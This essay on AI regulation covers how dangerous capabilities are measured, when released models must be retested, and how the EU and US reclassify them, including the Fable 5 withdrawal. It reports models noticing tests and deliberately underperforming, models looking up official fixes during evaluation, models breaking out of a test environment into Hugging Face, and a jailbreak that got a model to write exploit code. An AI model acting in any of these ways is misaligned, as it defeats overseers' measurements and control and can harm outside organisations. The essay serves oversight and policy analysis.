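Poor elicitation can come from a mistake in the set-up as well as a small budget. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite evidence that models fine-tuned for one scaffold lose up to 29 points in another. An evaluator who tests every model in the same scaffold for fairness may therefore badly underestimate some of them.

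A faulty set-up can also make a score too high. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official repair in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the connection. Wren gained internet access in June, so a regulator that found a higher score that month would need to check whether the system had worked out the answers or looked them up.

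A test that is nearly saturated can't show much further improvement. A model that solves 98% of the tasks can gain at most two percentage points, however much a new scaffold improves it. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test, and that many other public tests are close to saturation. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents surpassed every public hacking test within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*).

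AISI's private tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, which leaves the upper end of their estimated time horizons very uncertain. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes the institute as saying that without this cap the horizons "become impossible to calculate". The cap keeps the results comparable but also makes them too low. The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is apparently an extrapolation.

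Chance and minor settings can also change a score, and a developer could present the difference as progress. Ten runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points, according to research that Liu and Han cite. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes work by Epoch AI in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same science test, depending on the configuration.

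An error margin does not correct for a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but fails 15 of those because it notices the test and either becomes cautious or deliberately underperforms. It scores 45%, with a margin of about 10 points, so the reported range of 35% to 55% excludes the true figure of 60%. A larger test would only narrow the range around the wrong number. Evaluators can make tasks resemble real work, read the records of what the model did and compare its scores with what customers see in use, but they still cannot be certain that they have found its best performance.

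### Writing a capability profile

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) offers a useful way to define a score. It treats success as a function

*A*(model, protocol; tasks, information, environment, scaffold, budget),

where the protocol is the procedure for using the model and the information is whatever it can see while it works. A regulator can turn that list into a form for the evaluator to fill in. For Wren's June system it might look like this.

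| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | April fine-tune, with a code that identifies the exact file |
| Scaffold and tools | May scaffold, command line, internet access with known solutions blocked |
| Tasks | 200 unpublished exercises in each area |
| Protocol | One attempt per task, with feedback on success |
| Budgets | 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Safeguards | None |

Test records should identify the exact version of the model tested, even for a closed model. McFadyen and colleagues note that AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview under the same name, and that the newer one was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The records should also list safeguards separately, so that readers don't mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

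The results should then cover each area of risk at more than one budget. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the usual 95% error margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A model that succeeds on 62 of 200 tasks scores 31%, with a 95% margin of error of 6.4 percentage points either way under the normal approximation. For a similar score on only 50 tasks, the margin would be almost 13 points. The approximation works poorly near 0% and 100%, where an evaluator should use a more exact method.

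| Area (invented results) | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into practice servers | 14% ± 5 | 31% ± 6 | Still rising, so treat as a lower bound |
| Solving problems in biology experiments | 22% ± 6 | 23% ± 6 | Little gain from a larger budget |
| Finding known faults in software | 97% ± 2 | 98% ± 2 | Saturated, needs harder tasks |

Comparing scores at these two budgets shows whether the score is still rising, though testing at more budgets would show the curve more clearly. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when the score rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. If the score is rising faster than that at the largest budget, the evaluator should either raise the budget or report the score as a minimum.

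The profile should also include the cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed. If 200 attempts cost $10 each and 62 succeed, the cost per success is about $32. A later scaffold that cut that figure to $1 would deserve attention even if the success rate stayed at 31%.

### When a rise is large enough to count

The evaluator first has to rule out chance. Suppose that in March the original Wren solved 40 of the 200 server tasks, or 20%, with a basic scaffold and 50 million tokens per attempt. The June system solved 62 of the same tasks. It succeeded on 34 that had defeated the March version and failed on 12 that the March version had solved. With *b* for the new successes and *c* for the new failures, the margin on the difference is about

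1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The rise is therefore 11 points, with a margin of 6.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Repeating both tests would also show how much the scores vary when nothing changes, which a single run of each cannot show.

Both tests must use the same token budget. If the March test had allowed only 2.5 million tokens, part of the rise might have come from the larger budget in June. The simplest safeguard is to keep the March file and scaffold and retest them under the June conditions.

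An evaluator using a small test may miss a real rise in capability. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the evaluator would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. A developer shouldn't be able to escape stricter duties by showing "no significant change" on 45 tasks. But a regulator that checks 20 areas and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each should expect about one false alarm per round, so it should confirm any surprising rise on new tasks.

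A real rise may still be too small to matter, so the regulator needs a threshold in each area, set in advance and tied to a level of danger. If the threshold for breaking into servers is 25%, Wren's June score of 31% is above it, but the score's uncertainty range of 24.6% to 37.4% extends slightly below it. Wren has almost certainly improved and has probably crossed the threshold.

The rule should specify which figure decides such a case. Requiring the whole range to be above the line would leave Wren out of the stricter class by less than half a point. If it were enough for any part of the range to reach the line, the March version would already have been in that class, because its range extended to 25.5%. A sensible compromise is to require a larger test when the central estimate is above the line. With 800 tasks, a score of 31% would have a margin of 3.2 points, which would put the whole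 range above the line.

Davidson and colleagues suggest adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level officials consider dangerous. If enhancements typically add 10 percentage points in the year after release, a regulator worried about performance above 25% might apply the first precautions at 15%. The buffer would also cover some models that never become dangerous. It is easier to justify for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once a later test confirms that their capabilities have risen.

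## Deciding when a released model must be tested again

A safety buffer leaves room for unmeasured capability gains, but someone still has to decide when to measure them. Constant testing is impractical because a full evaluation takes weeks. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's chapter on systemic risk, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. A developer that updates its model every two weeks would release two more versions in that time.

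Heron, a hypothetical model that runs only on its developer's machines, gets a full evaluation before release and then 26 updates in a year. Most of the updates are routine, but three are larger. One important event involves no update.

| Week | Event | Effect on a short automated hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks, 23 times | Routine update | +0.4 points each |
| 12 | Further training in reasoning | +4 points |
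| 21 | Outside researcher publishes a scaffold that makes Heron much better at breaking into servers | None, because the test uses the developer's scaffold |
| 30 | New tool | +5 points |
| 44 | Developer loosens a filter | None, because the test runs without safeguards |

### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed date is the simplest retest trigger. A six-month rule requires full tests in weeks 26 and 52, regardless of how the developer assesses its own updates. The weakness is that testing can lag behind changes in the model. If a capability gain occurs at a random time, the next test starts half an interval later on average, or 13 weeks, and takes another four weeks to complete.

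The best interval depends on how quickly a model changes and how much harm an undetected gain could do. Let *c* be the cost of a full test, *g* the number of dangerous gains a year, *h* the expected harm from leaving one undetected for a year and *T* the interval in years. Tests and undetected gains together cost

*c*/*T* + *g* × *h* × *T*/2

a year, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*gh*)). With the $200,000 test from the earlier example, two gains a year and $800,000 of expected harm, the best interval is six months. If the harm were four times as large, it would be three months. Nobody knows *h* precisely, but the square root makes the rule forgiving, since a fourfold error in *h* changes the interval only by a factor of two.

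A declared change is a change that the developer reports before releasing it. This trigger allows testing before the public gets the new version, but the amount of testing depends on which changes count. If every update counts, Heron would need 26 full tests a year, or 520 business days of testing. A year has about 260 business days, so two teams would have to test full-time all year. Every update, including urgent repairs to safeguards, would reach users at least four weeks late.

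If only material changes trigger a retest, Heron needs three full tests, in weeks 12, 30 and 44. But the 23 routine updates together add 9.2 points, more than either of the large gains, and none looks material on its own. The developer also has no change to declare in week 21, because someone else wrote the scaffold.

A rule that requires a full test after a jump in score can catch slow drift if the jump is measured from the last full test. Suppose the developer runs the short test on every update and orders a full test when the score has risen at least 4 points since the last full one. That happens in weeks 12, 30 and 52. If the developer compared each version only with the one before it, the routine updates would never trigger a full test, however many it released, because each one raises the score by less than 4 points.

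At $3,000 each, the 26 short tests cost $78,000. They miss the looser filter, the researcher's scaffold and any skill they do not cover. They also produce false alarms. If the difference between two short tests has a standard error of 2 points, an unchanged model will seem to gain at least 4 points about 2.3% of the time. Over 26 checks with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 45%.

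Outside signals include incidents, complaints, and reports from whistleblowers and researchers. They are the best way to learn about a capability that the developer's own testers failed to find, and they require little work until one arrives. But they depend on someone noticing the problem and telling the right person, and when the signal is an incident, the harm may already be done.

A signal can easily reach the regulator late, as Europe's experience in 2026 shows. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report, that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened separate channels for public complaints, for companies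 that build on other firms' models and for whistleblowers.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Uuk writes that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

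| Trigger | Full tests in the year after release | Weeks | What it misses or finds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 2 | 26, 52 | Any change can wait up to 26 weeks |
| Every update | 26 | Every second week | The scaffold, unless testers adopt it |
| Declared material change | 3 | 12, 30, 44 | Slow drift and the scaffold |
| Rise of 4 points since the last full test | 3 | 12, 30, 52 | The looser filter and the scaffold |
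| Outside signal | 1 | 21 | Whatever nobody reports |
| All except "every update", with the six-month clock restarting after each full test | 4 | 12, 21, 30, 44 | Dangers that nobody tests for or reports |

The combined rule requires only one more full test than a rule based on declared changes alone, because the triggers overlap and each full test resets both the clock and the baseline. Including the short tests, it costs $878,000 a year, against $5.2 million for a full test of every update. It would cost more in a year with more surprises, but a regulator has little reason to rely on only one trigger.

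There are fewer options for an open-weight model such as Wren. Strangers who modify it don't declare their changes, and its developer cannot see how they use it. Someone could still test the most popular modified versions on fixed dates and follow up researchers' reports. They could at least use the results to warn potential victims and help classify later models.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses all four kinds of trigger and two levels of testing. Developers run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose these points and must justify them in a written safety framework. The points may depend on time, training compute, compute per answer, users' access to the model or what the model can operate.

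A full assessment comes before the first release. The developer must repeat it when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code gives these examples:

- The model's capabilities or behaviour change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People start to use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
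- The model or a similar one is involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better testing methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.
- A condition occurs that the developer had itself listed as one that would undermine its justification.

The list covers discovered capabilities as well as newly gained ones. An attack like the one on HAWK would be grounds for a new assessment even though nobody had changed the model. The condition that developers write in advance is also useful because it commits them before they know the result. For example, Heron's developer might state that the risk is acceptable only while the model solves fewer than 25% of the server tasks. The developer would then find it difficult to argue that 31% was immaterial.

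If the developer deliberately makes a change that calls for a new assessment, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. Developers need not repeat parts of an assessment that are still valid, so a second one may take much less work than the first.

Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. They can skip the update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every risk. A weakness of the exemption for unchanged models is that they may have capabilities the developer has failed to find. The general duty to reassess still applies if evidence of such a capability appears.

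Developers have separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights. These deadlines don't apply to completing a new test.

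Heron's developer would probably need full assessments in weeks 12, 30 and 44, and another after the researcher's report in week 21. The periodic report adds none, because the gaps are all shorter than six months. Whether anyone notices the slow drift depends on the developer's chosen trigger points. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter explain that they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each had a model like Heron, the AI Office would have about 60 updated reports to read each year.

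### Later versions judged no riskier

The Code reduces the work for a version that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a new version might qualify for biological weapons but not for hacking. It must satisfy three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the new version to cause the harm.
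2. The new version scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that would materially increase the risk.

The developer does not need independent outsiders to evaluate a qualifying version, and can skip the six-monthly report if the version qualifies for every risk. The developer also does not have to give outside researchers the free access that the Code otherwise requires, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. These exemptions save money on harmless updates, but they also exclude some of the people most likely to notice a harmful one.

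The choice of reference model determines how much drift the rule allows. Each of Heron's 23 routine updates adds 0.4 points to its score, which is well within the error of most short tests. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, the score can rise by 9.2 points without any single comparison showing a meaningful change. The increase eventually becomes obvious if the developer instead compares every version with the one it tested before release.

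The Code does not clearly rule out such a chain. A reference model must generally have completed the full assessment, but the text leaves some doubt about whether a version that used the exemptions counts. A regulator could settle this by requiring developers to compare each version with the last one that independent evaluators tested.

Models that were on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as references, even if they have not gone through its full assessment. The developer must know the older model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This was a practical way to start the system, but it lets a version qualify by resembling a model that nobody tested to the Code's standard.

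If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. Heron would receive 13 more updates in that time. Six months may be reasonable for missing paperwork, but it is far too long if someone has just discovered that the reference model can break into hospital networks. The general duty to reassess should apply sooner in that case, although it has no fixed deadline.

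### Developers' own rules

An early version of Anthropic's safety policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated enhancements. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so if a developer needs half as many operations to reach the same capability, each operation counts double. On the scale used earlier, where ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a hacking score, a fourfold rise adds about 6 points. The six-month limit covered fine-tuning and scaffolding, which can improve a model while adding little compute.

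That rule no longer applies, and newer texts rely more on judgement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal law, notes that US companies have signed the EU Code, under which each developer sets and justifies its own trigger points. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation would likewise require new test results for a model that is "materially more capable" than its predecessors.

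A word like "material" can cover a looser filter or a new tool, neither of which has an obvious effect on effective compute. But two developers can interpret it very differently. Outsiders may not notice, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. A numerical limit would work well as a backstop. The developer would still judge smaller changes itself, but a large enough rise in effective compute or a long enough interval would require a full test regardless.

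### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have found a way to avoid reviewing every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The plan describes the maker's intended changes, the protocol for testing them and their likely impact. As Choi and colleagues explain, a later change that follows the protocol and meets the agreed criteria needs no new submission. If a change fails, the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the maker record it but not put it into use.

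The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and the original conformity assessment covered it.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated this kind of control for software that screens people and companies in a lending process. The rules for flagging a case changed, and a program proposed edits to the software. A gate accepted an edit only if it significantly reduced errors on past cases and made no more than 0.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. The gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the 144 increased errors on past cases that the gate had not used.

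The same program made 550 edits, 309 of them harmful, under a weaker check that accepted any edit reducing the errors visible in recent work. Staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the software could appear to improve by flagging fewer cases. An AI developer that judged updates by user complaints could make a similar mistake, since someone who gets useful help with a crime will not complain.

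Approved tests can also go out of date. When Akhtyamov left the old answers in the tests after the rules changed, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including the correct one. The simulation used no language models, and its fixed list of possible edits always contained the correct one. The past cases used to check the gate closely resembled those it had used itself, so the absence of harmful edits is weak evidence that the gate works. The design also offers no protection if a supplier changes the model the software runs on.

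A plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model. The maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays knows what its product is for and can define an acceptable result, but nobody can list everything that users will do with Heron. Still, a safety regulator can set limits on the dangers it knows about without approving every use. The Code already names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

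| Part of the plan | Fracture-detection software | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining on images from new scanners | Routine fine-tuning and new languages, but no new tools or looser filters |
| Test protocol | A fixed set of X-rays kept out of training | Short tests in the four areas of danger, using fresh tasks |
| Criteria | Finds at least 95% of fractures, with no group of patients worse off | No score 4 points or more above the last full test |
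| Impact assessment | Harm from missed fractures and false alarms | Harm if the short tests miss a gain, and how quickly the developer could withdraw the update |

Such a plan could cover all 23 of Heron's routine updates and leave the changes in weeks 12, 30 and 44 for full tests. It would not cover a danger that nobody had listed. If a routine update made Heron good at manipulating electricity markets, all four short tests might miss it. The plan therefore needs an expiry date and a periodic full evaluation in which testers look for unexpected abilities. It also cannot bind outsiders who write scaffolds or modify open weights.

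The Code already contains part of this idea. Developers must describe the techniques they intend to use on a model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. The AI Office receives the description but does not approve it, and the Code sets no limits on the planned changes. Requiring approval and setting limits would probably save developers time on routine updates and give officials a better idea of what changes to expect.

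### OpenAI's missing thresholds

OpenAI's proposal of June 2, 2026 would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before public release. To let developers keep releasing small improvements, it calls for "clear thresholds" to decide which later versions need another evaluation, but it does not suggest any. A usable threshold would have to specify at least the skill being tested, the baseline version, the size of the increase and the test conditions. For example, it might require a new evaluation when a version's success rate on server tasks is at least 4 percentage points higher than that of the last fully tested version, with 50 million tokens per attempt.

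According to the proposal, evaluations before deployment may not show governments enough about how capabilities develop, so it would also add periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations and reports of critical safety incidents. This combination of triggers is sensible, but the proposal gives no interval for the assessments.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the whole plan depends on definitions and measurements that do not exist. "Severe risk", "critical safety incident" and the threshold for coverage are all undefined. Khan cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Incident reports would also miss open-weight models.

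This criticism applies strongly to retesting. A developer usually knows when it is launching a new model, but without a threshold it can call almost any later version a minor update. OpenAI could fairly answer that a technical agency should set the numbers, since any figure in a statute would soon be out of date. Congress could still tell the agency what a threshold must include and when to publish the first one.

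The deadline is a further weakness because CAISI would be more likely to miss it when developers released more versions. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, and if it failed to finish an evaluation in time, the developer could deploy the model without penalty. Khan counts roughly five leading developers. If each released one new model and three material updates a year, CAISI would have 20 evaluations to complete. A single team that needed four weeks for each could finish 13, so seven versions would go out without a completed evaluation.

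Khan suggests funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension is easier to justify for an update than for a new product, because customers can keep using the old version while they wait. The rule would need an exception for urgent safety repairs, which developers should release immediately and have evaluated afterwards.

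## Reclassifying a released model, hearing its developer and lifting the classification

A new evaluation has no legal effect by itself. Someone has to decide whether to reclassify the model and what its developer must do in the meantime. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act sets out steps for this. The US government had no comparable procedure in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after release. Three bills now in Congress would create one.

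### Entering the EU's stricter class by compute

A model enters the stricter class automatically if it meets the Act's test for systemic risk, usually by using more than 10^25 operations in training. Otherwise, it enters only if the European Commission designates it.

Kestrel is an invented model that runs on its developer's machines. The developer trains it with 9.2 × 10^24 operations and releases it in the EU on January 11, 2027. On March 1 the developer approves an update that will take another 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.07 × 10^25.

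Article 52, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the test or "it becomes known that it will be met". Kestrel's two weeks therefore start when the developer approves the update, before the new training begins.

The developer may send a rebuttal with the notification. The rebuttal must show that Kestrel, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. This is hard to show for a planned update, because the new version does not exist yet and the developer must rely on forecasts and small trial runs. Article 52 mentions no later chance to rebut and sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

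| Date in 2027 | Event | Do the stricter duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Developer releases Kestrel | No |
| March 1 | Developer approves the update | No |
| March 15 | Last day to notify the Commission and send a rebuttal | No |
| April 5 | Training passes 10^25 operations | Yes |
| June 14 | Commission rejects the rebuttal | Yes |

The "yes" for April 5 is an interpretation. Article 51 classifies a model as soon as it meets the test, and nothing in Article 52 suspends the duties while the Commission considers a rebuttal. A developer could argue that the model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk only once the Commission rejects its arguments, which suggests that the question was open until then. The first reading is probably right, but the Act does not settle the matter explicitly.

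If the developer never notifies the Commission, the Commission may also designate the model, but only after becoming aware of it. Because the Commission tolerates a 30% error in compute estimates, Kestrel's developer could honestly put the total at 8.5 × 10^24 and see no reason to notify.

### Entering by designation

Suppose instead that the developer abandons the update. On April 12 an outside programmer publishes a scaffold that lets Kestrel break into practice servers. Kestrel's training compute has not changed.

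The developer should still notify the Commission if it realises that Kestrel now matches the most advanced models, because the legal test is capability, and compute only creates a presumption of it. But the developer can easily persuade itself that Kestrel falls short. If it doesn't notify, the Commission can still designate Kestrel under Article 52(4), either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel.

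Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send such an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter class. Only the first ground appears in Article 52(4). The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and identify a contact at the provider. The Commission then decides using the seven criteria in Annex XIII and is not bound by the alert.

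| Date | Event | Do the stricter duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| April 12, 2027 | Programmer publishes the scaffold | No |
| May 24, 2027 | Scientific panel sends an alert | No |
| September 6, 2027 | Commission designates Kestrel | Yes |
| March 6, 2028 | Developer can first request a reassessment | Yes |
| June 5, 2028 | Commission reassesses Kestrel and keeps the designation | Yes |
| December 5, 2028 | Developer can request another reassessment | Yes |

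Only the six-month waiting periods in this table come from the Act. It sets no deadline for the panel to raise an alert or for the Commission to act on one, so the 21 weeks between the scaffold and the designation could be much shorter or longer.

During those weeks, Kestrel's developer has the same duties as any provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation. The Commission can demand information and test the model. But the developer does not yet have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents or protect the weights against theft to the standard that the stricter class requires. The Commission would have an expert warning on file for 15 of the 21 weeks.

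### How the developer gets a hearing

Article 52 does not provide for a hearing before the Commission designates a model on its own initiative. EU law gives anyone facing an adverse individual decision a general right to be heard, so the Commission would have to let Kestrel's developer comment. But the Act does not set how long the developer has to comment or what evidence it may see, whereas FSOC must send a company its reasons and offer a hearing on a fixed timetable.

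After the decision, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision", and the Commission "may" then reassess. A developer that simply disagrees does not qualify, which saves officials from rehearing the same argument every six months. It is less clear whether a mistake made before the decision but discovered afterwards counts as a new reason, for example if the developer learns in December that the panel's tests had leaked their answers. A sensible reading would accept any evidence that the developer could not reasonably have presented earlier.

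A developer that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has to sue in the EU's General Court within two months. The designation normally stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court would examine the Commission's reasoning much as a US judge examined FSOC's in the MetLife case. A decision that listed the Annex XIII criteria without explaining how Kestrel met them would be vulnerable to annulment.

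### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission began by requesting information from providers in August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

The case shows that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Providers' duties generally depend on placing a model on the EU market, and a company may never have offered the escaped version to anyone. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the main training run. If the Act were read to cover only models placed on the market, the Commission could have to deal with the most capable models at the stage when it has the least authority over them.

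Questioning a company does not reclassify its model. Some summary websites report that the Commission has designated particular models, but they cite no traceable decision. These claims may come from confusing designation with the automatic route, which places a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in the stricter class without a Commission decision. A designation would be a formal act addressed to a named provider, and without one the claims are best treated as unconfirmed.

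Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list, and it is unclear whether the Commission had published one by early December 2026. The list matters to companies that build products on other firms' models, because they may have no other way to learn that a model has changed class. To be useful to them, it would have to state which version of a model entered the class, when and by which route. If the list had a separate entry for models under review, customers would learn about Kestrel in May instead of September.

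### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

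The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

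Fable 5 had become partly unguarded, in the sense used earlier. It had gained no capability, and the Amazon researchers had found none that its developer didn't already know about. The EU's classification ignores safeguards, so it would not have changed. The American action still had the effect of a reclassification, because it moved a product on general sale into a class that almost nobody could use.

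Anthropic negotiated the models' return with the government. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to *Fable’s return and fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had brought "significant progress". The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

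Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond the Amazon technique. It promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of significant jailbreaks (techniques that bypass safeguards), and computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued existing cooperation. But a company whose main product is off the market cannot easily refuse such requests, and no statute defined what the government could ask for in return for lifting the controls.

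Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the danger was small. It reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing group, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear why the old ones justified a recall. The government may have had other evidence, or it may have acted on a report before testing it. Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes weeks of work to "analyze and approve" the model but gives no standard that another developer could apply.

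It is therefore difficult to tell which kind of release this was. The product had a new classifier, and officials had new evidence that weaker models could do the same things. But weaker models could already do those things on June 12, so if that was decisive, the directive was a mistake from the start. The next developer would need to know which of the two mattered to decide whether to repair its product or compare it with rival products.

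Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Constellation Research wrote that the most important lesson of the episode was the lack of a set process for approving models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, saw an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks might have allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but they would not have stopped an American from using the technique.

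### Measuring the severity of a failed safeguard

Anthropic drew a more technical lesson, which is that developers and governments have no common way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a framework that scores each one on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
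- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain it

The first version gives no formula for combining the scores, and the choice of formula could decide a case. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing beyond existing tools and worked for few tasks. It also consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it may have been easy to use and, after June 12, easy to learn about. If each criterion runs from 1 to 4 and the technique scores 1, 1, 4 and 4, adding the scores gives 10 out of a possible 16, which looks moderately serious, but multiplying them gives 16 out of a possible 256, which looks trivial.

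Multiplying the scores seems more accurate, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is harmless however easy it is. But it makes the result depend heavily on the first score, and therefore on which other tools the assessor compares the model with. A government that reclassified models based on the framework would itself need to control that comparison.

### Duties while a classification is pending

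Kestrel's developer had no stricter duties for 21 weeks, while Anthropic lost two products within hours. A regulator needs an intermediate measure for a model it suspects but has not finished testing.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that a suspected model is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would do $10 million of harm a week. Light interim duties that prevent half the harm would be worth $1 million a week on average. If they cost the developer $100,000 a week, the regulator should impose them. A complete shutdown would prevent all the harm and be worth $2 million a week, but it might cost the developer and its customers $20 million. The shutdown becomes the better choice only if the possible harm is much larger. If the harm were $1 billion a week, the shutdown would be worth $200 million and the light duties $100 million, and the extra $100 million would easily exceed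 the cost of the shutdown.

Light duties on the developer would keep the situation from getting worse while testers work. The developer could be required to preserve its records, report serious incidents, give evaluators access and keep existing safeguards at least as strong as they are. Most importantly, it should not publish the weights, because that is the one step it could not reverse.

Interim duties also need an end date. If they lapse after, say, 30 days unless the regulator extends them with written reasons, officials cannot prolong them by doing nothing. Urgent cases could follow FSOC's emergency procedure, which allows ten days to request a hearing. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, long enough for Anthropic to have requested a hearing under such a rule.

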